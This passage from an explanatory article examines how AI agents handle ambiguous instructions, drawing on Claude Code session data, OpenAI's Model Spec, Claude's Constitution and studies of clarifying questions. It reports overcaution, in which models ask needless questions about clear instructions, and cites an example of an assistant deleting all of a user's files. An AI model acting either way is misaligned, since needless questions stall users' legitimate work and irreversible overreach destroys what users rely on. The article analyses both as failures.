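Most of these experiments used simulated users, but Anthropic has published figures from its own customers. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

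Claude Code most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of stops. Another 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to get approval before an action. These figures don't measure how often it misread a vague request and carried on, which was the most common error in the experiments.

Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that a planning feature in the product may affect the figures. Claude itself also classified the reasons for stopping, and the researchers couldn't check its classifications by reading the sessions, which were private. It is still encouraging that Claude asks more often on complex tasks, since they have more details an agent could get wrong.

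### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It says the model should respect both the explicit wording of an instruction and the intent behind it. In one of its examples, an assistant misunderstands a request to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the user's files. To prevent such mistakes, the model should consider which of its actions depend on guesses about what the user wants, and ask questions "as appropriate". It should also take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

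Checking whether an action depends on a guess works well for "or". Sending the report to Priya as well as Dana depends on a guess about whether the user would mind both people having it, but sending it to Dana alone doesn't. An assistant that followed this guidance would send one email, then stop or ask before sending another. The guidance's reference to intent also matters because longer thinking made most of the tested models read "or" more literally.

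Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favors good values and judgement over strict rules. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct any rules the company might write. For an ambiguous "or", Claude would have to work out for itself something like the comparison between the inconvenience of a question and the harm of a mistake. Elsewhere, Anthropic writes that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks.

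The table sets this guidance beside what researchers measured.

| Guidance | Measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: ask "as appropriate" | GPT-5.1 asked almost nothing in the block game; GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of incomplete workplace sessions |
| Anthropic: ask when a task is ambiguous | Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of incomplete workplace sessions and about 36% of contradictory writing tasks; Claude Opus 4.5 asked about most omissions in the block game |

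Asking few questions doesn't automatically breach OpenAI's guidance, because "as appropriate" doesn't set a rate. But in the block game, the points determine when a question is appropriate, and GPT-5.1 should have asked Lisa roughly a dozen questions instead of none. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the guidance.

Claude Opus 4.5 asked Pia too many questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 let most contradictions pass without comment. Simply telling Claude to ask about ambiguity more often would help with the contradictions but could lead to more needless questions to Pia.

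### Acting without a question

In the experiment with contradictory writing tasks, He and colleagues added a prompt telling four older models to look for contradictions and ask about them. GPT-4o then asked about 96% of the contradictory instructions, up from 1%, but it also asked about 40% of the instructions that contained no contradiction. For the other three models, the share of needless questions ranged from 22% to 53%. A similar prompt about "or" would probably produce even more needless questions, because many users who write "or" would be happy with either person.

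Questions are also a poor fit for long tasks that nobody is watching. By January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted over 45 minutes, although the typical one lasted about 45 seconds. If the agent asks a question five minutes after the user has gone to lunch, it may do nothing for an hour. But misreadings are also more serious in long tasks, and Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* points out that agents with less oversight have more room to misread what users want.

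One solution is to ask everything at the start, while the user is still there. Li and colleagues designed their programming tasks this way because clients can't always answer questions during a long project. In the freelance conversations behind the tasks, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. Before starting a long list of jobs, an assistant could search the list for "or" and ask about the few cases that matter.

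The assistant could also act on the most likely reading and tell the user what it did, for example, "I sent the report to Dana. Should Priya have it too?" The user can ignore the message if one recipient was enough. He et al. prefer asking a question to stating an assumption when requirements contradict each other, because the user then decides which one to give up. With "or", the user gives up nothing if the assistant starts with one email.

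There is some indirect evidence that people like assistants to state their assumptions. *Implicature in Interaction* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) used prompts that spelled out for the model what a user was implying, and people rated the resulting answers as more relevant and better. But the experiment didn't test answers that told the user what the model had assumed.

A stated assumption only helps if the user reads it. Experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. But they also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, so they are still paying attention.

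The assistant can also begin with a step that is easy to undo. After "Delete every file that is encrypted or older than a year", it could move all 58 files to a recoverable folder and mention that 12 of them fit both descriptions. For the report, it could email Dana and leave an unsent draft to Priya. Most agent actions seem to be reversible. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

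Stating an assumption or writing a draft doesn't help if the first email could itself cause harm. If a user writes "Send the salary review to Dana or Priya" with only one of them in mind and the assistant picks the other, telling the user afterwards won't make the review confidential again. An assistant that suspects the user has only one person in mind should find out which one before sending anything.
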